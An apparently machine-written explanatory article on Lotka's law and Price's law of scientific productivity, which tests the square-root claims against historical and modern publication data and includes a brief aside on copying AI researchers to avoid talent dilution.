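# Lotka's law, Price's law and the share of eminent scientists in a growing field

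## What do Lotka's law and Price's law claim?

Lotka's law and Price's law are two rules of thumb about how unevenly scientists publish. Most people who publish a scientific paper write only one or two, and a small minority write dozens or hundreds. Lotka's law gives the number of authors at each level of output, and this number falls in a regular way as output rises. Price's law is the claim that half of a field's papers are written by the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, about 100 would write as much as the other 9,900. Price also claimed that the number of eminent scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists. This is a separate claim about quality, but people often confuse it with Price's law.

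Alfred Lotka was an American mathematician known to biologists for his equations on predators and their prey. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), he wanted to find "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science". He began by counting the entries under each name in an index of chemistry papers and in a set of historical tables of physics.

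Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, took up the subject in four lectures at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which became the book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The sociologist Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, wrote a foreword to the enlarged edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986). They call Price the father of scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, and mention that he liked to speak of laws where others would have spoken of hypotheses.

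### Authors, papers, citations and honours

Most of these studies count anyone whose name appears on a paper as an author. Price defined "scientist" just as broadly. In *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, a recorded talk, he proposed counting anybody who has ever written or co-written a paper in a scientific journal. Under this definition, a doctoral student who published one chapter of a thesis and left for industry adds as much to the head count as a professor with 300 papers.

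The inequality also depends on the length of the period. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price pointed out that over a short interval nearly every author has just one paper. The inequality emerges over years, as most authors stop publishing and a few continue.

Each paper counts as one unit, whatever its length. When a paper had several authors, Lotka credited only the senior author, but in many modern counts each co-author gets credit for a full paper. A citation is an entry for an earlier paper in a later paper's reference list, and researchers count citations as a rough measure of how much others have used a piece of work. Honours include prizes, seats in national academies and entries in encyclopaedias. "Eminent" and "elite" can refer to any of these measures, so a claim about an elite is definite only if its author specifies the measure and the cut-off.

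Scientists who publish more tend to be more eminent, but there are exceptions. Shockley (1957), a physicist who had shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, granted that most scientists know colleagues who publish trivial findings as fast as they can, and that a few outstanding people publish very little. He still defended paper counts because the studies he drew on had found a surprisingly close correlation between how much scientists publish and how eminent they become.

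### Heavy tails

Human height does not have a heavy tail. The tallest man in a thousand is perhaps an eighth taller than average, and the tallest 1% of men account for little more than 1% of the total height. Top-level sport is similar. In *The Science of Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) cite the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, where the first three runners finished in 9.81, 9.89 and 9.91 seconds.

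Wang and Barabási describe a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 per cent published at least one paper every year, but they were named as authors on 41.7 per cent of all the papers.

A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are common enough to make up a large part of the total. Incomes are a familiar example, and Price compared authors to the millionaires and peasants of "a highly capitalistic economy". The average is a poor guide to the typical case in such a distribution. For example, the average number of papers per author is well above what most authors have written, because a few very long publication lists pull it up.

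### Lotka's law

Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with k papers falls as a power of k, with exponent α. If A authors have one paper each, about A/k^α authors have k papers each. In the classic form α is 2, so a quarter as many authors have two papers as have one, a ninth as many have three, and a hundredth as many have ten. Black (2004) gives the general form in *Lotka's law*, an entry in a dictionary of algorithms from the US standards institute NIST, and adds that the exponent is often nearly 2.

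Setting α at 2 also settles what share of authors have only one paper. The groups have to add up to all the authors there are, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, continued for ever, comes to π²/6, or about 1.645. Single-paper authors are the 1 in that sum, so their share is 1/1.645, or 60.8 per cent. For a field of 1,000 authors the law gives these numbers:

| Papers per author | Authors |
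|---|---|
| 1 | 608 |
| 2 | 152 |
| 3 | 68 |
| 4 | 38 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 6 to 9 | 46 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 11 or more | 58 |

The 942 authors with ten papers or fewer write about 1,780 papers in total. The remaining 58 need to average only 31 papers each to match that. A larger exponent would mean fewer prolific authors. With α at 3, about 832 of the 1,000 authors would have a single paper and fewer than one would have ten.

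Price also used the inverse-square version, but counted articles over whole careers. According to *A foundational text in scientometrics* (2023), an essay on his book, he found that for every 100 scientists who publish one article there are 25 who publish two, about 11 who publish three and about six who publish four.

Lotka counted how many authors there are at each level of output. Summaries of his law sometimes misstate it as a rule about rank, on which the second most productive scientist writes a quarter as much as the first. Lotka did not think he had explained the pattern, and he warned that the mere form of such a curve throws "little or no light" on what produces it.

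### Price's law and the square-root growth claim

Price worded his law loosely in 1965. He wrote that "typically" about half of the literature comes from a group of authors about as large as the square root of the total number. In his example, a country has 1,000,000 publishing scientists, and 1,000 of them produce half of the literature by volume. He thought that the same 1,000 probably produced 70 to 80 per cent of the important content, because any link between how much people write and how much it matters must give the most prolific authors an even larger share of the important work.

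He also proposed a rule that the number of authors needed doubles with each further tenth of the literature. In his example, 2,000 scientists would cover 60 per cent and 4,000 would cover 70. The rule cannot hold for the whole literature, because 32,000 scientists would then have written all of it, yet the other 968,000 have also published by definition.

The group in Price's law becomes a smaller fraction of the field as the field grows, because a square root grows more slowly than the number it comes from. The group is 10 out of 100 authors (10 per cent), 100 out of 10,000 (1 per cent) and 1,000 out of 1,000,000 (0.1 per cent). Taken literally, Price's law implies that large fields are more unequal than small ones.

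The square-root growth claim concerns the quality of scientists, regardless of how much they publish. In June 1963 a reviewer of Price's book in The New York Review of Books wrote that the number of good scientists increases only as the square root of the number of all scientists. A field must then quadruple in size to double its number of good scientists. The reviewer also gave doubling times of 10 to 15 years for science as a whole and 20 years for very good scientists or very good work. Under a strict square-root rule, the second doubling time would be twice the first, or 20 to 30 years.

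Price drew an alarming conclusion about money from this, because he also reckoned that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. To triple the number of good scientists, a country would need nine times as many scientists and 81 times the budget. The review quotes a bill of more than double the gross national product of the United States. (On the reviewer's own round figure of 2 per cent of national product for research, 81 times comes to about 1.6 times the national product, which is absurd enough.)

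*Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) describes an older assumption among sociologists of science that science advances at a rate set by the number of talented people who enter it. Price objected that the number of high-quality scientists would grow more slowly than the total number of scientists, but Cole and Meyer's own study of newly appointed American physicists contradicted him.

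### Why Price's law does not imply the growth claim

The two claims are easy to confuse because both involve a square root. Suppose a field grows from 100 authors to 10,000, and throughout its history 2% of authors write something that ends up in the textbooks.

| | Field of 100 authors | Field of 10,000 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who write half of the papers | 10 | 100 |
| Authors whose work is in the textbooks | 2 | 200 |

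Price's law holds exactly at both sizes, yet the number of textbook authors has grown a hundredfold, in step with the field. Writing half of the papers is not the same as being eminent, and a list based on number of papers would miss Peter Higgs and Gregor Mendel. Higgs, who won a Nobel prize at 84 for predicting the Higgs boson, had written only 25 papers by then. Mendel, the founder of genetics, published seven. Wang and Barabási compare both with Einstein, who published 248.

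The growth claim does not follow from Lotka's law either. If the exponent stays fixed, the proportion of authors with ten or more papers is the same at every field size, so there are 64 in a field of 1,000 and 640 in a field of 10,000. An elite defined by a fixed number of papers therefore grows in proportion to the field. For the elite to grow only as the square root of the field, the cut-off has to rise as the field grows. It does so in Price's law, which defines the top group as the most productive authors who together write half the papers, however many papers each needs to qualify.

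### From growing fields to copied researchers

Together, the claims form an argument that growth lowers the average ability of a field's scientists. Suppose that a field of 10,000 scientists has 100 eminent ones, by some stated cut-off, and that it grows to 40,000. The square-root growth claim implies that it then has 200. The 30,000 recruits include 100 eminent scientists, or one in every 300, compared with one in every 100 in the original field. If eminence follows ability, the recruits are on average less able than the people they joined, which lowers the average for the whole field. This effect is called talent dilution.

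The next step of the argument concerns AI researchers, meaning software that can do research by itself. The owner of an AI researcher can run more copies by paying for more computers, without having to go further down a list of candidates. Every copy has the same ability, so a laboratory could expand a hundredfold without any fall in average quality. If the original were as good as an eminent scientist, every copy added to the staff would be too, which no human institution has ever managed by hiring.

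The premises of this argument need different kinds of evidence. Counting papers is enough to show that output is skewed, but showing that the number of eminent scientists grows only as the square root of a field's size requires counting eminent scientists in fields of different sizes. Concluding that talent is diluted also requires that eminence reflect ability. It might instead reflect how many names people in a field can remember, or how many prizes committees award each year. The copies are equally able because they are copies, but whether a thousand of them get a thousand times as much done depends on how far research can be split into parts that people or machines can work on at the same time.

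## How unequal are scientists' publication counts?

Lotka counted names in two indexes. The first was the *Chemical Abstracts* index for 1907 to 1916, which listed practically all new work in chemistry. He took only the names under A and B, left out companies because the number of people behind each one was unknown, and counted the entries for each of the remaining 6,891 people. The second was the index of 1,325 names in Felix Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, whose tables covered the whole history of physics up to 1900 but listed only outstanding contributions. This index let him check, to some degree, whether a pattern in the volume of work also held for work judged important.

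The shares were much the same in both sources, and close to the inverse-square law:

| Papers per author | Chemists | Share of chemists | Share of physicists | Inverse-square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1,059 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 493 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 287 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

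Only 484 of the chemists, or 7 per cent, had ten or more papers, but they wrote about 46 per cent of the total.

### From a straight line to an exponent

Lotka found the exponent by drawing a graph with logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples and a power law becomes a straight line. If A/k^α authors have k papers each, the logarithm of the number of authors is log A − α log k, so the line slopes downwards and its steepness is the exponent, α. Under the inverse-square law, 100 times fewer authors have ten papers than have one, so the line falls two tenfold steps for each tenfold step across.

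He fitted his lines by least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, close enough to 2 that he stated the law as an inverse square. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, repeated the calculation in a spreadsheet and matched both slopes to three decimal places.

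The slope determines how fast the numbers fall, but not the level they start from. Lotka set that level by requiring the shares of all the groups to add up to 1. With an exponent of exactly 2, the share of authors with a single paper is 6/π², or 60.8 per cent, as calculated earlier. With the chemists' exponent of 1.888, it is 56.7 per cent. A steeper slope always means a larger share of authors who publish only once.

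### The authors Lotka left out

Lotka left the most productive people out of both fitted lines. He fitted the chemists' line to output levels up to 30 papers and the physicists' line to levels up to 17, because too few people had published more than that to give steady numbers. This excluded 71 chemists, about 1 per cent of the sample. The omission matters for a study of inequality because, by Bensman and Smolinsky's count, chemists with more than 30 papers accounted for a sixth of all the chemistry papers.

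The most extreme case was Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist with 346 entries in ten years, or one every ten or eleven days. Lotka pointed out that no one could have done this unassisted. He credited only senior authors, so the head of a busy laboratory got the credit for the assistants' work, and an assistant who was never the senior author was not counted.

Among the 6,891 authors in Lotka's table, fewer were very productive than his inverse-square law predicts. He found 71 with more than 30 papers, where the law implies about 137, and four with more than 100, where it implies about 42. Yet he wrote in a footnote that there were somewhat more very productive people than the law predicts.

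The mathematics of Lotka's law gives a reason to expect it to fail for the most prolific scientists. Under the law, the number of scientists with k papers is proportional to 1/k², so their combined output is proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, and each tenfold range of k adds roughly the same amount to it. The law therefore predicts about 9,500 papers from chemists with 11 to 100 papers each, and about the same number from chemists with 101 to 1,000. The first group did write about 9,100 papers, but only four chemists had more than 100, and they wrote 676 in total.

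### Refitting the chemistry data

Fitting a line to logarithms has other faults besides the missing tail. Every point has equal weight, although the point for one paper represents 3,991 chemists and the point for 30 papers represents seven. Levels of output with no chemists drop out, because zero has no logarithm. Only 66 of the 346 levels had any chemists, and most of the gaps were near the top, so the graph makes the decline there look gentler than it was. When Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted a line to all 66 points, the slope fell from 1.89 to 1.81.

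A close fit on such a graph is also weak evidence for a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman concluded in a 2009 article on power laws in empirical data that this kind of check is unreliable. Power laws are hard to recognise because there are large random swings in the tail and because it is difficult to know the range over which the law is supposed to hold. Bensman and Smolinsky agree with them, even though they found that Lotka's lines account for 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in the points the lines cover.

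Statisticians now prefer maximum likelihood, which uses each author's paper count instead of points on a graph. For any proposed exponent, the formula gives the probability that an author has exactly k papers. Multiplying these probabilities for all 6,891 chemists gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and the best exponent is the one that maximizes this likelihood. Smolinsky got an exponent of 1.97 for a pure power law.

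He then tried a power law with an exponential cut-off, which multiplies 1/k^α by an extra factor that shrinks as k grows. In his fit the factor is e^(−0.0173k). It hardly matters for most authors, since it is 0.98 at one paper and 0.84 at ten, but at 100 papers it is down to 0.18. The exponent in this version is 1.82. The fitted formulas imply the following numbers of chemists:

| Chemists with | Lotka's count | Inverse-square law | Pure power law, α = 1.97 | Power law with cut-off, α = 1.82 |
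|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paper | 3,991 | 4,189 | 4,108 | 3,939 |
| More than 30 papers | 71 | 137 | 156 | 84 |
| More than 100 papers | 4 | 42 | 49 | 5 |

A formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the one without it, so Smolinsky tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce. His test statistic was 117.8, above the threshold of 6.64 for significance at the 1 per cent level. He warned that with more than 6,000 authors, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. But the difference is large for the most prolific chemists, as the pure power law implies twelve times as many with more than 100 papers as Lotka found.

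### Other fields and other periods

Exponents for other literatures are often well above 2. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly*, counted authors of papers on artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2017. Of 23,460 authors, 18,995 (81 per cent) had a single paper, and the best-fitting exponent was 2.84. The inverse-square law implies 61 per cent. The gap of 20 percentage points is more than ten times what their test allowed, so their figures rule out the law, although Ahmad and colleagues concluded that it held.

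Their review of earlier work lists an exponent of 2.49 for dentistry, about 3 for computer science, 3.5 for information science and 4 for library science. It is hard to say how much of this variation comes from the fields themselves. For computer science, a second study the same year brought the exponent back to 2 by taking papers from a large collection of journals. The boundary of the field matters because a narrow search makes many people seem to have published only once. A statistician with 20 papers, one of them on artificial intelligence, counts as a single-paper author in that literature. The treatment of prolific authors matters too. In research on nutrition in Bangladesh, the law fitted only after the investigators excluded the most productive people, much as Lotka had done.

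Price's point about short intervals implies that a longer period should lower the exponent. But Lotka's chemists and the researchers publishing on artificial intelligence both had ten years, so period length cannot explain the difference between 1.89 and 2.84. Lotka's two sources show the opposite of what Price's point implies, with a slightly higher exponent for centuries of physics than for a decade of chemistry. This is probably because Auerbach's selection would have left out most of each physicist's lesser papers.

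### Sharing the credit for a paper

Lotka's rule of crediting only the senior author is now rare, and few papers have a single author. The choice of rule can change both the number of authors and the distance between them. For one paper with ten authors, the three common rules work like this:

| Rule | Senior author | Each of the other nine | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior author only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
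| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fractional credit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose the other nine authors are students who never publish again. Full credit adds nine single-paper authors to the field, which raises the exponent, while Lotka's rule adds none. Full credit also favours people who work in large groups. It gives a laboratory head with 30 ten-author papers ten times the output of a theorist who wrote three papers alone, but under fractional credit both have three papers.

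Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, applied fractional credit to about 350,000 articles from six leading journals: *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Physical Review Letters* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each author of a paper with n authors got 1/n of it, and an author's total for a journal was the sum of these "paper shares". The adjustment is large because the average number of authors per article ranged from 3.5 (*Nature*) to 9.1 (*Physical Review Letters*). Petersen and colleagues admit that equal shares are crude, since they give too little credit to whoever did most of the work and too much to the rest.

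### A lognormal body with a heavy tail

Petersen and colleagues combined two curves because no single curve described their authors' totals well. Most authors' totals follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the totals form a bell curve. The totals of the top 8 per cent or so, those with more than about one full share in the journal, follow a power law. Its exponent ranges from 2.35 for *Physical Review Letters* to 2.74 for *Nature*.

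The two curves can look alike over a short range. On logarithmic axes, a power law is straight, while a lognormal bends downwards and keeps getting steeper. At one share, the lognormal fitted for *Science* falls about as fast as a power law with exponent 2.7, close to the fitted tail's 2.6. By ten shares, it falls as fast as a power law with exponent 5.6. Of the roughly 82,000 authors with completed careers in the *Science* data, the lognormal alone would put only a handful above ten shares, while the fitted tail puts about 160 there.

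So a lognormal predicts too few extremely productive authors in these journals, whereas a pure power law predicted too many among Lotka's chemists. The comparison is loose, because the two data sets differ in period and in how they assign credit. Petersen and colleagues also counted publications within one journal at a time, so the *Nature* total for somebody with five papers there and fifty elsewhere leaves out the fifty. They fitted productivity only with credit divided among coauthors, so their exponents do not show how much dividing it changed the results.

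The typical author has one or two papers under any of these curves, but the choice of curve greatly affects estimates of how much the most prolific authors contribute, and therefore matters for Price's law.

### Fifteen million authors

Wang and Barabási describe a study of more than 15 million scientists, *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014). It used everything in Scopus, a commercial database of scientific literature, from 1996 to 2011, which came to 25.8 million items and 15,153,100 author profiles. Just under 1 per cent, or 150,608 people, had published in every one of the 16 years.

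These continuous authors had a median of 94 papers each over the period, compared with one for everyone else. They wrote or co-wrote the 41.7 per cent of papers mentioned earlier, and 2,778 (87.1 per cent) of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

The figure of 41.7 per cent overstates this group's share of the work, because it counts a paper in full even if one continuous author wrote it with nine students. Ioannidis and colleagues also give the average number of papers per person, which was 122.7 for the continuous authors and 4.9 for the others. Multiplying these averages by the size of each group gives the continuous authors about 18.5 million of 92 million author credits, or about 20 per cent, when every co-author is credited with a full paper. The top 1 per cent of Lotka's chemists had a similar share, a sixth of the papers, though he selected them by output and the Scopus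 group qualified by publishing every year. The most productive 1 per cent of Scopus authors must have held at least as much of the credit as the continuous authors.

Long author lists may also raise the 87.1 per cent figure, because each additional author is another chance to include a continuous author. If continuous authors filled a fifth of the places on every list at random, 89 per cent of ten-author papers would have at least one. Ioannidis and colleagues do not report how many authors the most cited papers had, so it is unclear how far the figure exceeds what team size alone would produce.

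The 1 per cent figure also depends on requiring a paper every year. Another 73,145 people missed exactly one year. When Ioannidis and colleagues required only one paper in each two-year block, 465,181 people qualified, about 3 per cent of the total. Only 15,464 people had at least five papers every year, and 3,269 had at least ten.

Many of the other 99 per cent were students or technical staff, hospital doctors whose main work is treating patients, or company scientists whose employers care more about products than papers. Of all the profiles, 58.2 per cent had papers in only one calendar year. Of the people who published in 1997 but not in 1996, 28.5 per cent published again in 1998, and 2.9 per cent published every year for ten years.

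Some profiles are also wrong. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 continuous authors by hand and found that each was a single real person. Of 20 other profiles, two were fragments of a longer record, and five had names too common for the check to be conclusive. Fragments inflate the number of authors with short records, but joining them up would add few continuous authors.

These figures are now 15 years old and show no clear trend to extrapolate. The continuous authors' share of papers fell from 46.1 per cent in 1999 to 34.3 per cent in 2011, while the yearly number of papers roughly doubled, but Ioannidis and colleagues suspected that the decline was an artefact of how the group was defined. It includes only people who were already publishing in 1996. A scientist who started in 2000 and published every year afterwards is excluded, and the number of such scientists grows towards the end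 of the period.

*Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* provides a more recent count, covering 2,426 publications on seeing a doctor online, with data up to 2025. Of the 14,660 authors, 309 (2.1 per cent) had three or more of these publications. The inverse-square law would give 24 per cent, and the observed share corresponds to an exponent of about 4. The 309 contributed to about 24 per cent of the publications, and the most prolific had 16. Like the count for artificial intelligence, this one leaves out the authors' publications on other subjects, so it is a poor measure of how unequal their career publication counts are.

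## Does the square root of the authors write half of the papers?

The square root of the authors usually writes less than half of the papers. In the literatures researchers have checked, its share was between 9 and 44 per cent. Price's law follows from Lotka's inverse-square law only with an extra assumption about how much the most productive author writes, and in a large field nobody could write that much.

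### From the inverse-square law to a square root

In a field of N authors that follows the inverse-square law, about 0.61N/k² authors have exactly k papers. About 0.61N/k therefore have at least k papers, because the sum 1/k² + 1/(k+1)² + ... is close to 1/k.

Under the inverse-square law, every tenfold range of k contributes about the same number of papers, as in the predictions for Lotka's chemists. Suppose the most productive author has 10,000 papers. The ranges from 1 to 100 and from 100 to 10,000 papers each span two tenfold steps, so the authors with more than 100 papers write about half of the total. In general, if the most productive author has K papers, about 0.61N/√K authors have more than √K papers, and they write about half of the total.

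The last step is to choose K. The expected number of authors with at least K papers is 0.61N/K, which equals one when K = 0.61N. With that value, the group that writes half of the papers has 0.61N/√(0.61N) = √(0.61N) members, or about 0.78√N. In a field of 10,000 authors, that is 78 people, not far from the 100 expected under Price's law.

In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price first used a simpler case, which Urbizagástegui Alvarado quotes in *Elitismo na literatura sobre a produtividade dos autores* (2009). In it, a field has 100 authors, and the most prolific has 100 papers. Price reckoned that the top ten would write half of the papers and the top two a quarter. If the second author has 100/2 papers, the third 100/3 and so on, the top ten write 56 per cent. Price derived the law from ranks like these in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976),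 where he worded the share as "at least half".

The law also has a general form, in which the top N^a of a field's N authors write a fraction a of the papers. In a field of one million authors, 1,000 write half the papers, about 4,000 write 60 per cent and about 16,000 write 70 per cent. Price's 1965 rule that each further tenth of the literature takes twice as many authors agrees with this form only in a field of about 1,000 authors.

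### How much can one author write?

With K = 0.61N, the most productive author in a field of one million authors has about 600,000 papers, or 33 a day over a 50-year career. The average number of papers per author would also rise with the size of the field, from about 2.9 in a field of 100 authors to 8.4 in a field of one million.

Price discusses this problem in his 1976 article, where he cites a world record of 3,904 papers, attributed to T.D.A. Cockerell, an entomologist at the University of Colorado. Price concluded that the number of very productive authors falls faster than the inverse-square law predicts, with an exponent closer to 3. In a field of one million authors, an exponent of 3 gives the top author about 1,000 papers, and an exponent of 2.7 gives about 3,400.

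But the steeper curve is incompatible with the law Price had derived a page earlier. With an exponent of 3, his formula gives four authors in every six one paper, one author two, and the sixth three or more. The first five have six papers in total, and the sixth has six on average. One author in six therefore writes half of the papers. In a field of one million authors, that is about 167,000 people, whereas Price's law gives 1,000.

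Another way out is to keep the inverse-square law and put a lower limit on K. Egghe and Rousseau (1986), in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*, considered the case in which exactly one author has K papers and nobody has more. Then 0.61N/K² = 1, so K is only about 0.78√N, and the group that writes half of the papers grows as N^(3/4). If K is the same in every field, the group grows in proportion to N. For a field of one million, the approximation used above gives these results:

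| Papers by the top author | K in a field of one million | Authors who write about half | How this group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61N | 608,000 | 780 | as √N |
| 0.78√N | 780 | 21,000 | as N^(3/4) |
| 500 in every field | 500 | 26,000 | as N |

All three rows assume the same inverse-square law, so the square root comes entirely from the assumption about the top author. Paul Allison, Price and three co-authors had already made the general point in *Lotka's Law: A Problem in Its Interpretation and Application* (1976), an article that ended a dispute among them. They showed that the group could grow as any power of N from 1/2 to 1, depending on how K changes with the size of the field. According to Urbizagástegui Alvarado, they concluded that the truth of Price's law need not depend on the truth of Lotka's, and that only data on real authors could settle whether Price's law was true.

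With K fixed at 500, the group that writes about half is 2.6 per cent of authors at every field size. This equals the square root only in a field of about 1,500. The approximation is somewhat rough for such a low K, since these authors write 46 per cent of the papers. A full half takes 3.5 per cent of authors, which moves the matching size down to about 800. The share written by the top √N authors then depends heavily on the size of the field:

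| Authors in the field | √N | Authors who write half | Share written by the top √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 35 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 350 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 3,500 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 35,000 | 9% |

### Joining fields together

One objection to Price's law does not depend on Lotka's law. Suppose ten separate fields each have 10,000 authors and the same distribution of papers, and Price's law holds in each, so 100 authors write half of each field's papers. If we count the ten as one field of 100,000 authors, the 100 from each field, 1,000 in all, still write half of the papers, but Price's law gives √100,000, or about 316.

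This argument comes from the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021). In physics, an intensive quantity, such as pressure, stays the same when identical systems combine. The share of authors who write half of the papers should also stay the same when ten identical fields combine, but under Price's law it falls by a factor of √10.

Physics can count as one field or as twenty, and Price's law cannot hold for both the whole and the parts if the parts are alike. The law could still hold for some fields that grow naturally, as opposed to fields that an analyst has merged on paper, because a large field might allow its top authors to write more papers. But that would require a correct way to draw the boundaries between fields.

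The post also discusses the popular application of the law to a company's employees. If the share of productive staff shrank as companies grew, and if that share determined efficiency, a chain of ten supermarkets would be less efficient than ten separate shops. Competition should then break up large companies, yet companies often merge.

### The share of authors at other exponents

If the exponent is above 2, the top author no longer matters much and there is a simple formula for the share of authors who write half of the papers. It treats the number of papers as a continuous quantity that starts at 1 and has no upper limit. The share of authors with more than x papers is then x^(−(α−1)), and the share of all papers that they write is x^(−(α−2)). The second share equals one half when x = 2^(1/(α−2)). Putting this x into the first expression gives the share of authors:

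2^(−(α−1)/(α−2))

N does not appear in the formula, so the share is the same in a field of any size. It equals the square root only where 1/√N happens to have the same value:

| Exponent α | Share of authors who write half | Field size at which this equals √N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 |
| 2.2 | 1/64 | 4,096 |

The share is very sensitive to the exponent near 2. The formula fails at 2 or below because the average number of papers is infinite without an upper limit, so the result depends on K again. The formula is also less accurate at high exponents, because it treats the number of papers as continuous, which is a poor approximation when most authors have one or two. Price's distribution with an exponent of 3 gives a share of one sixth, while the formula gives one quarter.

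For the papers on artificial intelligence that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the fitted exponent of 2.84 implies that about 22 per cent of authors wrote half of the papers. That is some 5,100 of the 23,460 authors, while the square root is 153. The rule that 20 per cent of people produce 80 per cent of the output corresponds to an exponent of 2.16. With that exponent, about 0.7 per cent of authors write half of the papers, which agrees with Price's law only in a field of somewhat over 20,000 authors.

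### Tests of the law

Egghe and Rousseau showed that for the general form of Price's law to hold exactly, the number of papers by the top r authors would have to be proportional to the logarithm of r. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the most productive author would have no papers. A field can therefore fit the general form only approximately, and the fit has to be bad for the very top authors.

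The version about half of the papers is less demanding. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, turned it into an exact statement about probabilities and found a distribution that satisfies it. They looked for evidence that real authors follow this distribution but found none. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015), in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*, place this distribution in the larger family of Waring distributions but still present the square-root rule as a consequence of Lotka's law.

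Paul Nicholls tested Price's law on real and simulated data in *Price's square root law: Empirical validity and relation to Lotka's law* (1988). He complained that people in the field had accepted it as a law without checking it. In a textbook passage that Rousseau quotes in *Price and Rousseau* (2002), Egghe and Rousseau call the law "too simple" and credit Nicholls and Allison's group with showing this. Nicholls viewed Lotka's law much more favourably. In his doctoral thesis, *The Lotka Hypothesis And Bibliometric Methodology* (1987), he reanalysed earlier data with one consistent method and found that Lotka's law fitted surprisingly well once the exponent could vary.

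The most direct test is to rank the authors, take the top √N and count their papers. Urbizagástegui Alvarado lists several studies that did this, and adds one of his own on works about Lotka's law:

| Literature | Who counted | Share by the top √N authors |
|---|---|---|
| Entomology | Coile (1977) | 9% |
| Mathematics | Coile (1977) | 38% |
| Potato genetics | Gupta and colleagues (1996) | 26% |
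| Genetics | Gupta and Karisiddappa (1996) | 40 to 43% |
| Physics in India | Gupta, Sharma and Kumar (1998) | 13 to 44%, depending on the period |
| Works about Lotka's law | Urbizagástegui Alvarado | 38% |

Coile's two rows are the extremes of a study of 15 areas, in which the average share was 25 per cent. Every figure in the table is below half. Urbizagástegui Alvarado's own is probably too high, because he gave every co-author full credit. His bibliography had 376 authors, with a square root of 19, and he took the nearest group he could separate, the 17 people with five or more works. They had 144 credits, which he divided by 381 works, so a work that two of them wrote together counted twice. (The top two were Rousseau and Egghe, with 18 and 16.)

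Lotka's chemists don't fit Price's law either. There were 6,891 of them, and the top 83, the square root of that number, wrote about 18 per cent of the papers. Half of the papers came from about 600 chemists, or 9 per cent, made up of the 484 with ten or more papers and roughly 120 with eight or nine. In *Frozen Footprints*, Franceschet (2008) reports a much larger group, 1,350 chemists or 21 per cent, but he used a version of Lotka's table that stops at ten papers, and leaving out the most productive chemists makes the rest look more equal.

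In the Scopus data that Ioannidis and colleagues used, the square root of 15 million authors is about 3,900. To write or co-write half of the 25.8 million items, those 3,900 people would have had to average at least 3,300 each over 16 years, or about four a week.

### Is real output more or less concentrated than Price predicted?

In most of the literatures above, output is less concentrated than Price's law predicts, because half of the papers come from a group larger than the square root of the number of authors. Some summaries claim that output is more concentrated than the law predicts. Both can be true, since the direction of the error depends on the size of the field.

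In a field with the same distribution as Lotka's chemists, 9 per cent of authors write half of the papers, whatever the size of the field. Price's square root matches that share when the field has about 130 authors. In smaller fields, output is more concentrated than Price's law predicts. With 50 authors, the law predicts that seven people write half of the papers, when four or five are enough. Above 130 authors, the law predicts too few people, and the error grows with the size of the field. With 6,891 authors, it predicts 83, and the true number is about 600.

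The crossover comes at a larger number of authors in a more unequal field. With an exponent of 2.2, it is at 4,096 authors, as in the table above, so a literature of 1,000 authors could well be more concentrated than Price's law predicts. But the formula includes extremely prolific authors who are too rare to appear in most small fields, so real shares in such fields will tend to be less extreme than the formula suggests.

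The claim may also come from comparing percentages without working out the square root. In Scopus, 1 per cent of the 15 million authors appear on 41.7 per cent of the papers, which sounds extreme. Price's law requires a much smaller group to write half of the papers: the square root of 15 million is about 3,900 authors, or 0.026 per cent.

### A fixed percentage instead of a square root

Price was right that a small minority writes half of the papers, and the general form of Lotka's law describes that inequality fairly well. The square root of the number of authors can also be roughly the size of that minority in a single field of a suitable size, but it doesn't correctly describe how the minority changes as the field grows.

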